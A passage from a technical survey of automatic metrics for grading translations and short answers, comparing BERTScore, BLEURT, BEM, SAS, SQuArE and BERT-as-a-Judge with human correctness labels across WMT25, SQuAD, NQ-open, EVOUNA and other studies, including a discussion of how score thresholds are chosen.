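The order changed in the 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on texts that the organisers chose for their difficulty. Both columns of the table show accuracies, not correlations, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. For whole systems, accuracy is the share of system pairs on which the metric and the raters agree about which system is better, with partial credit that depends on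 how certain each verdict is. For single texts, it is the share of pairs of translations of the same source that the metric correctly orders or treats as tied.

| Metric | How it works | Whole systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Matched embeddings with idf weights | 0.791 | 0.558 |
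| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Matched embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on ratings | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the candidate | 0.572 | 0.494 |

BERTScore scored higher than COMET-22 and MetricX-25 on both measures, but it only tied with BLEU on whole systems and led it by 0.010 on single texts. Scores on single texts fall in a narrow range. Sentinel-cand, which the organisers included as a check, is given neither the source nor the reference, so it can measure little more than how good the candidate sounds. It scored 0.494 on single texts, slightly above GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking whole systems, which fits the formula above if its errors on single texts are large but mostly random. Newer language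 models have since replaced it, so its figures may not apply to current judges.

Lavie and colleagues call the success of the older metrics surprising and do not fully explain it. The texts were longer than in earlier years and the languages more varied, which may have hurt metrics trained on other material. Some translation systems had also used metrics such as COMET during development, so their translations suited those metrics better than they suited human raters. When the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have done this, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on whole systems, while BERTScore fell to 0.764 and BLEU to 0.769. This puts COMET-22 about level with BERTScore and BLEU but still behind YiSi-1 (0.789) and chrF (0.786), so the trained metrics do not regain the clear advantage they used to have.

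Nobody entered BLEURT or BARTScore, so the contest has no direct results for either. BLEURT was trained on the same kind of ratings as COMET and might have had similar trouble with unfamiliar texts.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these contests. *REBEAL* includes BERTScore because it remains popular, but relies on newer metrics, which it treats as the strongest available. *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), a study of translation from Coptic, made BERTScore its main metric because of the 2025 results. Both choices are defensible, since the ranking of metrics evidently depends on the languages, texts and systems tested.

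Agreement with human raters also depends on the quality of the references. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs whose human references had ranked above all the machine translations with pairs whose references had ranked much lower. BERTScore's system-level agreement was 0.148 lower for the pairs with poor references. The drop was only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text. BERTScore compares candidates only with the reference, so a flawed reference lowers the scores of good candidates that don't share its flaws. A reference answer that is incomplete or wrong must have the same effect.

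The organisers also worked out how far two translation systems' average scores had to differ for an 80% chance that raters would find a significant difference between them. The gap was about 0.014 for BERTScore and 3 points on BLEU's scale of 0 to 100. The BERTScore figure is for unrescaled scores with a multilingual model. It applies to averages over many texts, so it can't be used to judge the difference between two single answers.

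The organisers also tested how well each metric could detect catastrophic translations, a task closer to marking answers right or wrong. These were translations that raters gave less than 10 out of 100, often because the system had used the wrong language, dialect or script. For each metric, the organisers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which balances catching failures against avoiding false alarms. For English to Serbian, BERTScore reached an F1 of 0.50, while a second human rater reached 0.86. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the figures were 0.84 and 0.98. Even these results overstate how well the metrics perform, because the organisers used the human labels to choose each threshold.

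## Short answers compared with human labels of correctness

The original validations did not include answers to questions. Other researchers have since compared BERTScore and BLEURT with people's judgements of short answers, from a single name to a few sentences long. In most of these studies, counting or matching words agreed with people at least as well as BERTScore. BLEURT usually did somewhat better than BERTScore. None of the main studies tested BARTScore.

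### Reading comprehension

Chen and colleagues ran the first such test in 2019, soon after BERTScore appeared. They took 500 answers to questions about book and film plots (NarrativeQA), 300 to questions about everyday situations (SemEval) and 500 to questions from ROPES. One neural network wrote the NarrativeQA and SemEval answers, and a BERT model copied the ROPES answers from the passages. The team removed exact matches to the reference answers, and two raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was between 0.75 and 0.96. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and the human ratings.

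| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.752 | 0.642 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.570 | – |
| BLEU-1 | 0.617 | 0.443 | – |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.591 |
| BERTScore | 0.733 | 0.406 | 0.448 |
| BERTScore with question and passage | 0.741 | 0.415 | 0.434 |

BERTScore came close to the best metric on NarrativeQA but fell below even BLEU-1 on SemEval. This is surprising because SemEval answers are more freely worded than NarrativeQA answers, and matching by meaning should help most when wording varies. BERTScore did clearly worse than token F1 on ROPES, the only dataset with a token F1 result. Each dataset had answers from only one system, so the ranking might differ for other systems' answers.

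### Answers that share no words with the reference

Learned metrics are supposed to recognise correct answers written in entirely different words from the reference, but an average over all answers can hide whether they do. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports correlations separately for pairs of answers with and without shared words. Its 942 English SQuAD pairs consist of two human answers to the same question. Another 3,658 pairs, from NQ-open, a dataset of Google search questions, compare a system's answer with the reference. Each pair has one of three labels, roughly "different", "partly the same" and "the same". Two of the researchers labelled every SQuAD pair, and a third settled disagreements. The NQ-open labels came from an earlier contest and record whether the system's answer was correct.

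| Method (Pearson correlation) | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, further trained model | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Second human rater | 0.61 | 0.68 | – | – |

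SAS, the metric that Risch and colleagues propose, is a *cross-encoder*. Like BLEURT, it processes both texts together and outputs one number, but it was trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On SQuAD pairs with shared words, SAS scored 0.75 and the human rater scored 0.68. This comparison favours SAS because the researchers compared it with the majority label, but compared the human rater with one other person, whose labels are noisier.

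The NQ-open columns matter most for grading because they contain real system answers. On these, ordinary BERTScore was no better than ROUGE-L when the answers shared no words, and much worse than token F1 when they did. BERTScore did much better when run on a model trained to judge sentence similarity, but it still reached only 0.25 on answers without shared words.

Ordinary BERTScore scores from the first two of BERT's 12 layers agreed best with the SQuAD labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues had chosen the ninth layer for translation. The choice of layer made little difference here, so it does not explain the low correlations.

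Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, examined the same data to find the causes of the errors. They corrected some labels in NQ-open and removed duplicates and vague questions, which left 3,559 pairs. Of the wrong answers, 95% shared no word with the reference, so even one shared word was a good sign that an answer was correct. But their figures also imply that about a fifth of the answers with no shared words were at least possibly correct, and token F1 scores all of these zero.

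SAS's advantage on these answers depended on the statistic. Its Spearman correlation was 0.20, slightly below the 0.23 for BERTScore with the further trained model. Where answers shared words, SAS had the higher correlation, 0.65 to 0.45.

Names, including place names, caused many of SAS's errors, as did synonyms and different descriptions of the same person. Recognising that "Walter Padick" and "Randall Flagg" are the same character requires knowledge of a particular series of novels. SAS correctly gave "the NFL" and "National Football League" a high score of 0.90, while ordinary BERTScore gave the pair 0.43. SAS also had difficulty with numbers, scoring "11" against "eleven" at 0.09 but "eleven" against "11" at 0.89.

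Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also removed all pairs with a number in the reference. Among the remaining NQ-open pairs with shared words, ordinary BERTScore's Kendall correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.23, which fits Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that embeddings represent numbers poorly. But the correlations of SAS and the further trained BERTScore fell, so numbers were not the main problem for every model.

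### Answer equivalence

The studies so far asked raters how similar two answers were, or relied on a contest's correctness labels. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define the relation that grading against a reference requires. Given a question and a passage, a candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

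1. It contains at least the same relevant information as the reference.
2. It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

This relation depends on which answer is the reference. One of their questions asks what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" fails because it omits the important word "infrequent". If "rain" were the reference, "infrequent rain" would pass as a more informative answer. Token F1 and BERTScore's F1 give the same score in both cases.

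Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate. They first judged whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it was not, they judged whether it would give the person asking at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. A candidate counted as equivalent only if it passed both checks.

The dataset contains 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, all based on SQuAD questions. The candidate answers came from five copies of ALBERT for training and from three other systems of varying quality for testing. Bulian and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, which indicates good agreement between raters. Only about 2,500 examples had more than one rating, so the figure does not directly measure the reliability of the other ratings.

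They removed candidates that matched a reference exactly, since everyone agrees on those. About 45% of the remaining test pairs were equivalent, so a method that rejects every pair would be right 54.7% of the time. The metrics have to beat that figure, not 50%.

| Method | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy with a tuned threshold | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every pair | 54.7% | – | – |
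| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% | 0.524 |
| BLEURT | 73.0% | – | 0.637 |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 0.691 |
| LERC | – | 80.7% | 0.678 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% | 0.791 |

LERC and BEM are metrics trained on human judgements of answers, and BEM was trained on the training part of this dataset. BERTScore makes only about a third fewer errors than rejecting every pair would, while BEM makes about three quarters fewer. BLEURT's 73.0% can't be fairly compared with token F1's 82.9%, because only token F1's threshold was tuned. But BLEURT also has a lower Spearman correlation than token F1, and that measure needs no threshold.

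The best threshold for token F1 was 0.2, so almost any overlap in words counted as a match. SQuAD probably makes this rule look better than it is, because the systems copied their answers from the passage, and two overlapping extracts from one passage usually concern the same fact. A model that writes freely can easily repeat a word from the reference while saying something else. BERTScore used the base version of BERT here and might have done better with a stronger model.

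### Answers by newer systems

Some questions ask for a single fact but are answered in a whole sentence. *Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation* (Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2022) compared eight systems that answered MS MARCO questions this way. Five crowd workers judged whether each answer was correct. Across the eight systems, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and average metric score was 0.622 for BLEURT and 0.447 for BERTScore.

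Neither correlation is reliable with only eight systems. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.92 for BLEURT and from −0.38 to 0.88 for BERTScore. Two of the BERTScore averages, 0.993 and 0.995, also look like errors, since the other six lie between 0.890 and 0.908. Answers with such high scores would be nearly word-for-word copies of the references, and the BLEURT score is not correspondingly high for the system that averaged 0.993. Without these two values, BERTScore's correlation drops to about 0.33.

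BLEURT and human raters ranked two of the systems in opposite orders. People judged 83.7% of the first system's answers correct and 82.6% of the second's, but BLEURT scored them 0.512 and 0.555. The second system was trained on human-written answers from the same dataset as the references. Systems trained this way got the two highest average BLEURT scores, probably because they had learned to write like the references.

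Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, using their EVOUNA dataset. It covers 3,020 real Google searches from Natural Questions and 1,938 quiz questions from TriviaQA. Five systems answered each question: FiD, which retrieves passages and gives a very short answer, and four language-model systems from early 2023. The researchers labelled nearly 25,000 answers as correct or incorrect. On samples of 500 answers per system and dataset, agreement between raters (Cohen's kappa) was at least 0.86.

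The human labels follow the reference answers, even when a reference contains a factual error. The reference answer for where the greasers live in *The Outsiders* is "Tulsa, Oklahoma", so the raters marked "the East Side of town" as incorrect, although it is a reasonable answer.

The table shows the percentage of answers for which each method's verdict matched the human label. "Accept all" means calling every answer correct. Word matching accepts an answer that contains a reference answer, except for FiD, where the two must be identical.

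| Answers | Accept all | Word matching | BERTScore | BLEURT | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, FiD | 68.9 | 89.7 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 96.3 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 96.8 |
| Natural Questions, ChatGPT | 73.0 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 96.6 |
| Natural Questions, Bing Chat | 79.9 | 82.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 95.5 |
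| TriviaQA, FiD | 81.5 | 91.8 | 65.5 | 88.1 | 100 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 78.4 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 82.1 | 99.4 |
| TriviaQA, ChatGPT | 84.5 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 98.8 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 99.8 |
| TriviaQA, Bing Chat | 89.6 | 89.8 | 80.4 | 90.7 | 99.8 |

The paper reports 93.5 for BERTScore on GPT-4's TriviaQA answers, but its precision and F1 figures imply about 83.5. With that correction, BERTScore did worse in eight of the ten rows than accepting every answer as correct. BLEURT beat that baseline in nine rows, though often narrowly, but it beat word matching only on Bing Chat's answers.

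The two approaches also made different errors. On Natural Questions, word matching rejected many correct answers but accepted only about 4% of the wrong ones. BERTScore accepted just over half of the wrong ones, which is a serious failure for anyone using it to catch false answers.

BERTScore ranked systems poorly on Natural Questions, even when averaged over thousands of answers. According to the human labels, Bing Chat was the best of the five systems and FiD the second worst, but BERTScore accepted the largest share of answers from FiD and the smallest from Bing Chat. It put only four of the ten pairs of systems in the right order (a Kendall correlation of −0.2), compared with eight on TriviaQA. Word matching ordered nine pairs correctly on Natural Questions and all ten on TriviaQA. With 3,020 questions per system, random errors mostly cancel, so BERTScore's wrong ranking must come from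 consistent biases for or against particular systems.

Answer length is a likely source of bias. FiD's answers averaged about 5 tokens and Bing Chat's about 50. When the researchers sorted 100 BERTScore errors per system by cause, extra detail in a correct answer accounted for 4% of the errors on FiD's answers and 26% on Bing Chat's.

Wang and colleagues considered BARTScore but left it out because it gives a continuous score and doesn't label answers correct or incorrect. BERTScore also gives only a continuous score, but they tested it by setting a threshold of 0.5.

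Two later studies found even lower accuracy. For *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers from five language models to questions from five datasets, including a medical exam. Annotators judged by majority vote whether each answer matched the reference. BERTScore agreed with the annotators on 48.8% of answers and BEM on 82.3%. The published figures imply that the annotators accepted about 73% of the answers, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using BERTScore. BERTScore must have rejected about two thirds of the correct answers, whereas in EVOUNA its main weakness was accepting wrong ones.

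The study reports nearly identical results for BLEURT and BERTScore, which match to the fourth decimal place on two of three measures. Such different metrics are unlikely to produce results that close, so one row may be a reporting error.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested BLEURT on answers from 36 models to 15 sets of questions. A language model labelled the answers for correctness, and its labels agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. With a threshold of 0.5, BLEURT matched the model's labels on 29.0% of answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and 23.5% for CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. An encoder that the team trained for the task reached 90.8% and 88.2%, helped by training on labels from the same language model.

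BLEURT seems to have rejected nearly every answer. The accuracies of its base and large versions differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on all 15 sets, even though the two versions score texts quite differently. Both are 15.1% accurate on an easy science exam and about 85% accurate on a hard mathematics contest. Rejecting every answer would produce these figures if the models got 85% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones right. The result therefore shows that 0.5 was a useless threshold for these answers, but not how well BLEURT would rank them.

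### Why similarity is a poor guide

One common explanation is that short answers give the language model little context. If the whole answer is "Paris", the model cannot distinguish the city from a person of that name.

Supplying the missing context has helped little, however. When Chen and colleagues computed the embeddings of each answer together with the question and passage, BERTScore's correlation rose by about 0.01 on two datasets and fell by about 0.01 on the third. Deutsch and Roth (2022) also gave BERTScore context in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, a study of metrics that evaluate summaries through question answering. They labelled 600 pairs of short phrases by whether the two meant the same. BERTScore processed each phrase within its original text but compared only the phrases. With the best threshold for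 each set of 200 pairs, its accuracy was 81.0%, 79.5% and 82.5%, compared with 84.0%, 79.5% and 91.0% for token F1.

Another explanation is that whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question, which the metrics do not take as input. Bulian and colleagues give the example of "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", which are equivalent answers to a question about what type of teacher is retiring most, but not to one about schools. In a yes-or-no example from Balamurali and Cheng, a model was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality and replied that both were American. The reference answer is "yes", which has almost nothing in common with the reply unless one knows the question.

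The missing question matters for individual answers, but it explains only a small part of BERTScore's errors on SQuAD. On one system's answers, BEM reached 90.7% accuracy with the question as input and 89.3% without it, while BERTScore reached 74.5%. Most of the gap remains when BEM is given only the two answers, so its training on equivalence labels must account for much of it. Yes-or-no questions are rare in SQuAD, and the question would probably matter more in a dataset with many of them.

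BEM was also more accurate when it distinguished the reference from the candidate. A version that treats the two symmetrically had an accuracy of 84.6%, five points below the ordinary version.

### The threshold problem

A metric that ranks answers well can still produce many wrong verdicts. The table shows invented scores for eight answers and the verdicts they would receive under two thresholds.

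| Answer | Human label | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 0.52 | Accept | Reject |
| B | Wrong | 0.58 | Accept | Reject |
| C | Wrong | 0.60 | Accept | Reject |
| D | Correct | 0.64 | Accept | Reject |
| E | Wrong | 0.66 | Accept | Reject |
| F | Correct | 0.72 | Accept | Reject |
| G | Correct | 0.76 | Accept | Reject |
| H | Correct | 0.82 | Accept | Accept |

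The Pearson correlation between scores and labels is 0.78, higher than any that BERTScore reached in the studies above. The metric scores the correct answer higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts all eight answers, four of which are wrong, and a threshold of 0.8 misjudges three. A threshold of 0.62 would misjudge only one.

Wang and colleagues call a threshold of 0.5 the most natural choice, and *CLEV* (2025), a study of language-model graders, also uses 0.5, with a DeBERTa model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) uses 0.8 because it agreed best with human raters. However, 0.5 is not a natural cutoff, because its effect depends on the model and layer used to compute the score. With RoBERTa-large, it would accept practically any answer, since even unrelated English sentences average about 0.83.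 With the early BERT layer that Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus used, it rejects "the NFL" for "National Football League".

A threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another, even when the same model produces the answers. In EVOUNA, 82.5% of FiD's answers to Natural Questions passed the BERTScore threshold, but only 56.8% of its answers to TriviaQA did. Human raters judged more of the TriviaQA answers correct, at 81.5% compared with 68.9% for Natural Questions.

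The best threshold also depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose the scores of wrong and correct answers follow normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct. Accuracy is highest where accepting and rejecting are equally likely to be right, which happens at

$$t^{*} = \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

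The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second lowers the threshold when most answers are correct and raises it when most are wrong. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$, $\mu_1 = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the best threshold is 0.56 if 70% of the answers are correct and 0.61 if 45% are.

Those two shares are close to those in Bulian and colleagues' data, where 69.9% of the training pairs and about 45% of the test pairs were equivalent. In this example, using the training threshold on the test data would lower accuracy from 84% to 81%. The mismatch may have lowered BERTScore's accuracy by a few points in their study, where tuning on the training data improved it by only 0.6 points. But a better threshold could hardly have closed the gap with BEM, because BERTScore also ranked the answers much less accurately.

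## Metrics trained to recognise equivalent answers

BERTScore may do badly on short answers because its language model is too small to judge them, or because it was never trained to recognise equivalent answers. Model size cannot explain the gap between BERTScore and BEM on the data from Bulian and colleagues, since both metrics ran on BERT-base. With tuned thresholds, BERTScore was 70.9% accurate, while BEM, which had learned from similar labels, was 89.8% accurate.

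But BEM was trained on answers to the same kind of questions, rated under the same instructions, so some of its lead may come from the similarity between its training and test data. Results from metrics trained on other data show how much of the gain remains without that similarity.

### Learning from other labels

LERC, a metric from 2020, was trained to predict the human ratings in MOCHA, a dataset of answers to reading-comprehension questions. It takes the passage, question, reference answer and candidate answer as input. MOCHA focuses on free-form answers from systems, and Bulian and colleagues note that its candidates and rating task differ considerably from those in their own dataset. On their dataset, LERC was still almost ten points more accurate than BERTScore, but two points less accurate than token F1.

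AVA (Vu and Moschitti, 2020) needs no new ratings because it builds its training examples from questions with many answer sentences that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. It pairs each correct sentence, as the reference, with every other sentence for the same question. The pair is a positive example if the other sentence is also correct, and a negative example otherwise. A question with 20 correct and 80 incorrect sentences yields 20 × 19 = 380 positive examples and 20 × 80 = 1,600 negative ones. From 245 questions, this produced 533,659 training examples, though the examples for any one question are very similar.

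The team trained RoBERTa-base on different parts of the input and measured F1 on the correct answers in a separate test set:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Question and reference | 0.070 |
| Word-overlap features (no language model) | 0.400 |
| Reference and candidate | 0.625 |
| Question and candidate | 0.671 |
| Question, reference and candidate | 0.738 |

The version without a reference did better than the version without the question. The model must therefore be learning partly to recognise whether a sentence looks like a suitable answer, which is useful but could also lead it to accept a plausible falsehood. Comparison with the reference also transferred poorly. When the training examples came from Wikipedia pages instead of the wider web, F1 on the same test set fell to 0.458 for the full input, below the 0.580 for question and candidate alone.

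Lee and colleagues kept the existing similarity metrics but changed the word weights. Their model, KPQA, is a BERT classifier that takes the question and an answer sentence and estimates how likely each word in the answer is to belong to the key phrase. It runs once on the reference and once on the candidate. It was trained on datasets that mark the exact answer within a longer sentence, without using ratings of correctness. The resulting weights replace idf in BERTScore's weighted average and can also be applied to the words in BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L. For the answer that gave a hypothesis test seven steps instead of four, the new weights lowered ROUGE-L from 0.713 to 0.127, close to the human rating of 0.063.

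The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of correctness, before and after the weighting. AVSD contains questions about videos.

| Metric | MS MARCO | AVSD | NarrativeQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.349 → 0.675 | 0.580 → 0.719 | 0.634 → 0.716 | 0.359 → 0.362 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.309 → 0.698 | 0.585 → 0.712 | 0.707 → 0.774 | 0.566 → 0.742 |
| BERTScore | 0.463 → 0.673 | 0.658 → 0.729 | 0.785 → 0.782 | 0.630 → 0.741 |

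The weights helped most on MS MARCO, whose answers average 16.6 words. They made no difference to BERTScore on NarrativeQA, where answers average 4.7 words, most of them already key words. On MS MARCO, weighted ROUGE-L overtook weighted BERTScore. This is probably because the weights, like idf, cannot make the embeddings of "four" and "seven" less alike, while a lexical metric scores that pair 0.

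Including the question made little difference. The classifier raised BERTScore to 0.673 on MS MARCO with the question and to 0.657 without it. Leaving MS MARCO out of the training data lowered the figure more, to 0.602.

Lee and colleagues also found a higher Spearman correlation for BERTScore on the SemEval ratings than Chen and colleagues had, 0.602 compared with 0.406. The difference is probably due to different settings. With the higher figure, BERTScore no longer trails BLEU-1.

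SQuArE (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) is built on DeBERTaV3-Large and compares an answer with several references at once, including wrong ones. Its input is the question, the candidate answer and normally five references, each labelled correct or incorrect. An incorrect reference can help distinguish between answers that a correct one supports equally. For example, asked which Dwayne Johnson films came out in 2017, one system might answer "Baywatch and Jungle Cruise" and another "The Fate of the Furious and Baywatch". A correct reference that mentions only *Baywatch* supports both, but a reference that dates *Jungle Cruise* to 2021, labelled as an incorrect answer, counts against the first.

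On a large set of web answers, SQuArE's accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.5% when all the references were correct. A model given only the question and the candidate answer reached 79.0%, so the references added about four points. SQuArE also correlated better than BERTScore and BLEURT with crowd workers' verdicts on generated answers from three datasets. For answers to TREC-QA questions, the Pearson correlation was 0.862 for SQuArE, 0.646 for BERTScore and 0.341 for BLEURT. The approach needs labelled wrong answers, which many datasets lack.

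Gabburo and colleagues also tested SQuArE on Bulian and colleagues' short answers. Trained only on full sentences, it was 57.2% accurate. After further training on the short answers, it reached 90.8%, just ahead of BEM's 89.7%. Suitable training data therefore added about 34 points, while using a larger model than BEM added at most about one. The chance that SQuArE scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one also rose, from 0.718 to 0.966. That measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold cannot account for the 34 points.

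BEM had the opposite weakness. On full-sentence answers from WikiQA it was 86.3% accurate, but it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy is misleading here because one label must far outnumber the other, since the language model Falcon-40B was 96.3% accurate despite ranking the answers no better than chance. Training on correctness works, but each metric is reliable mainly on the style of answer it learned from.

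### How BEM works

BEM (BERT matching) was trained on 9,090 rated examples. It takes the candidate, reference and question as one sequence, in that order and separated by markers, and outputs the probability that the candidate can replace the reference.

Bulian and colleagues also tried giving BEM the passage. Adding the question had raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5% on the same answers. Although the raters had the passage, only two or three of the 100 random examples the team inspected required a close look at it. The training data therefore contain few examples from which BEM could learn to use the passage, and those are hard for people too. Passages are also long and mostly irrelevant to the comparison.

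Keeping the candidate and reference in a fixed order helps BEM more than including the question does, since the symmetric version of BEM lost five points. For a question about what causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of the reference "HIV/AIDS". A metric can accept this answer and reject the same pair with the roles swapped only if it distinguishes the candidate from the reference.

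BEM scores also fall less than token F1 when there are fewer references. With all available references, about three per question, BEM's estimates of three systems' accuracy were within 1.4 percentage points of the human figures. With a single reference, its estimates fell by about 4 points, while average token F1 fell by about 7.5.

To test BEM outside SQuAD, its developers took 300 answers to NQ-open questions from a system that searches Wikipedia. They excluded exact matches and judged the rest themselves, and BEM's judgements matched theirs on 87%. This is encouraging, but the system copied its answers from retrieved text, just as the SQuAD systems did.

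A language model that writes its own answer may add a middle name or a more precise date, and the addition may be false. BEM's developers warn, based on a small experiment, that it generally accepts such answers. The training data is probably the reason. When a system copies its answer from a relevant passage, extra detail is nearly always true, so the data contained few examples of a longer answer being worse.

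### Why agreement falls on answers by language models

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested BEM on 1,490 answers from twelve systems to 301 NQ-open questions. Ten of the systems retrieve text before answering. The other two are versions of the language model InstructGPT, one with 64 example questions and answers in its prompt. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was true without knowing which answers were references, and used a search engine when necessary. A third settled the 13.6% of cases on which they disagreed.

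Exact match rejected 493 answers that the judges considered correct, and BEM still rejected 217 of those. Some of these rejections are correct by BEM's own standard, which is equivalence to the reference answer. For example, one question asks for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, and the right answer, "Mestizos", is not equivalent to the incorrect reference, "K'iche'". Faulty references and ambiguous questions account for about 14% of the 493 cases, or roughly 70, and BEM did little better than exact match on these.

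The two InstructGPT versions show a more serious problem:

| System | Exact match | BEM | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 63.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 59.5% | 75.8% |

BEM put them in the wrong order. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements with extra information. The judges found 86 of its answers wrong, and 47 of those contained claims they could not trace to any source. BEM accepted 18 of the 47. BEM accepted about 191 answers in total and the judges accepted 215, so BEM must also have rejected at least 42 correct answers. The two kinds of error partly cancel in BEM's estimate of the system's accuracy, which makes its individual verdicts look more reliable than they are.

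The same reversal occurred on a second dataset of questions from a 2002 contest. Across the twelve systems on NQ-open, though, BEM's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking, compared with 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. BEM was a large improvement for systems that give short answers based on retrieved text.

*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) reports a far better figure for its new dataset of questions about photographs of landmarks, plants and animals. BEM agreed with a human judge on 96% of answers, and was stricter than the judge on 3% and more lenient on 1%. Exact match, even with allowances for small differences in numbers, agreed with the judge on only 68%.

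The studies differ mainly in the answers they used. Mensink and colleagues tested BEM on 100 questions with three answers each. Human experts wrote these answers with the right Wikipedia page open, so the answers are unlikely to contain invented details. For 86% of the questions, most of the experts' answers matched the reference, so there were probably few wrong answers for BEM to detect.

The judges also had different tasks. Mensink and colleagues' judge decided whether an answer matched the reference, which is what BEM learned to predict, while Kamalloo and colleagues' judges decided whether an answer was true. The 96% is good evidence that BEM recognises equivalent wording in careful answers, but weak evidence that it can grade a language model, which Mensink and colleagues went on to use it for.

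### BERT-as-a-Judge

BERT-as-a-Judge, published in April 2026, addresses the gap in BEM's training by learning from answers that language models wrote. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, on about a million triplets, each with a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer. The candidates came from models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time.

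The labels came from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large language model. It was instructed to compare the candidate's final answer with the reference, ignore any reasoning before it, and use no outside knowledge. The metric is therefore trained to predict whether that model would judge an answer equivalent to the reference.

One alternative was pattern matching, the usual method on benchmarks. The prompt requires the model to finish with the words "Final answer" followed by its answer, and a program extracts the text after those words and compares it with the reference. This fails whenever a model departs from this format, as Llama-3 70B did on more than 60% of the mathematics questions. On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching underestimated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 percentage points.

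The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched Nemotron's. An asterisk marks question sets absent from the encoder's training data. Qwen-3 0.6B and Gemma-3 12B are language-model judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. The "trained" column shows Qwen-3 0.6B after training on the same data as the encoder.

| Question set | Pattern matching | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 0.6B, trained | Gemma-3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
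|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice* | | | | | |
| ARC-Easy | 88.2 | 54.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.0 | 50.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| MMLU | 88.1 | 50.2 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
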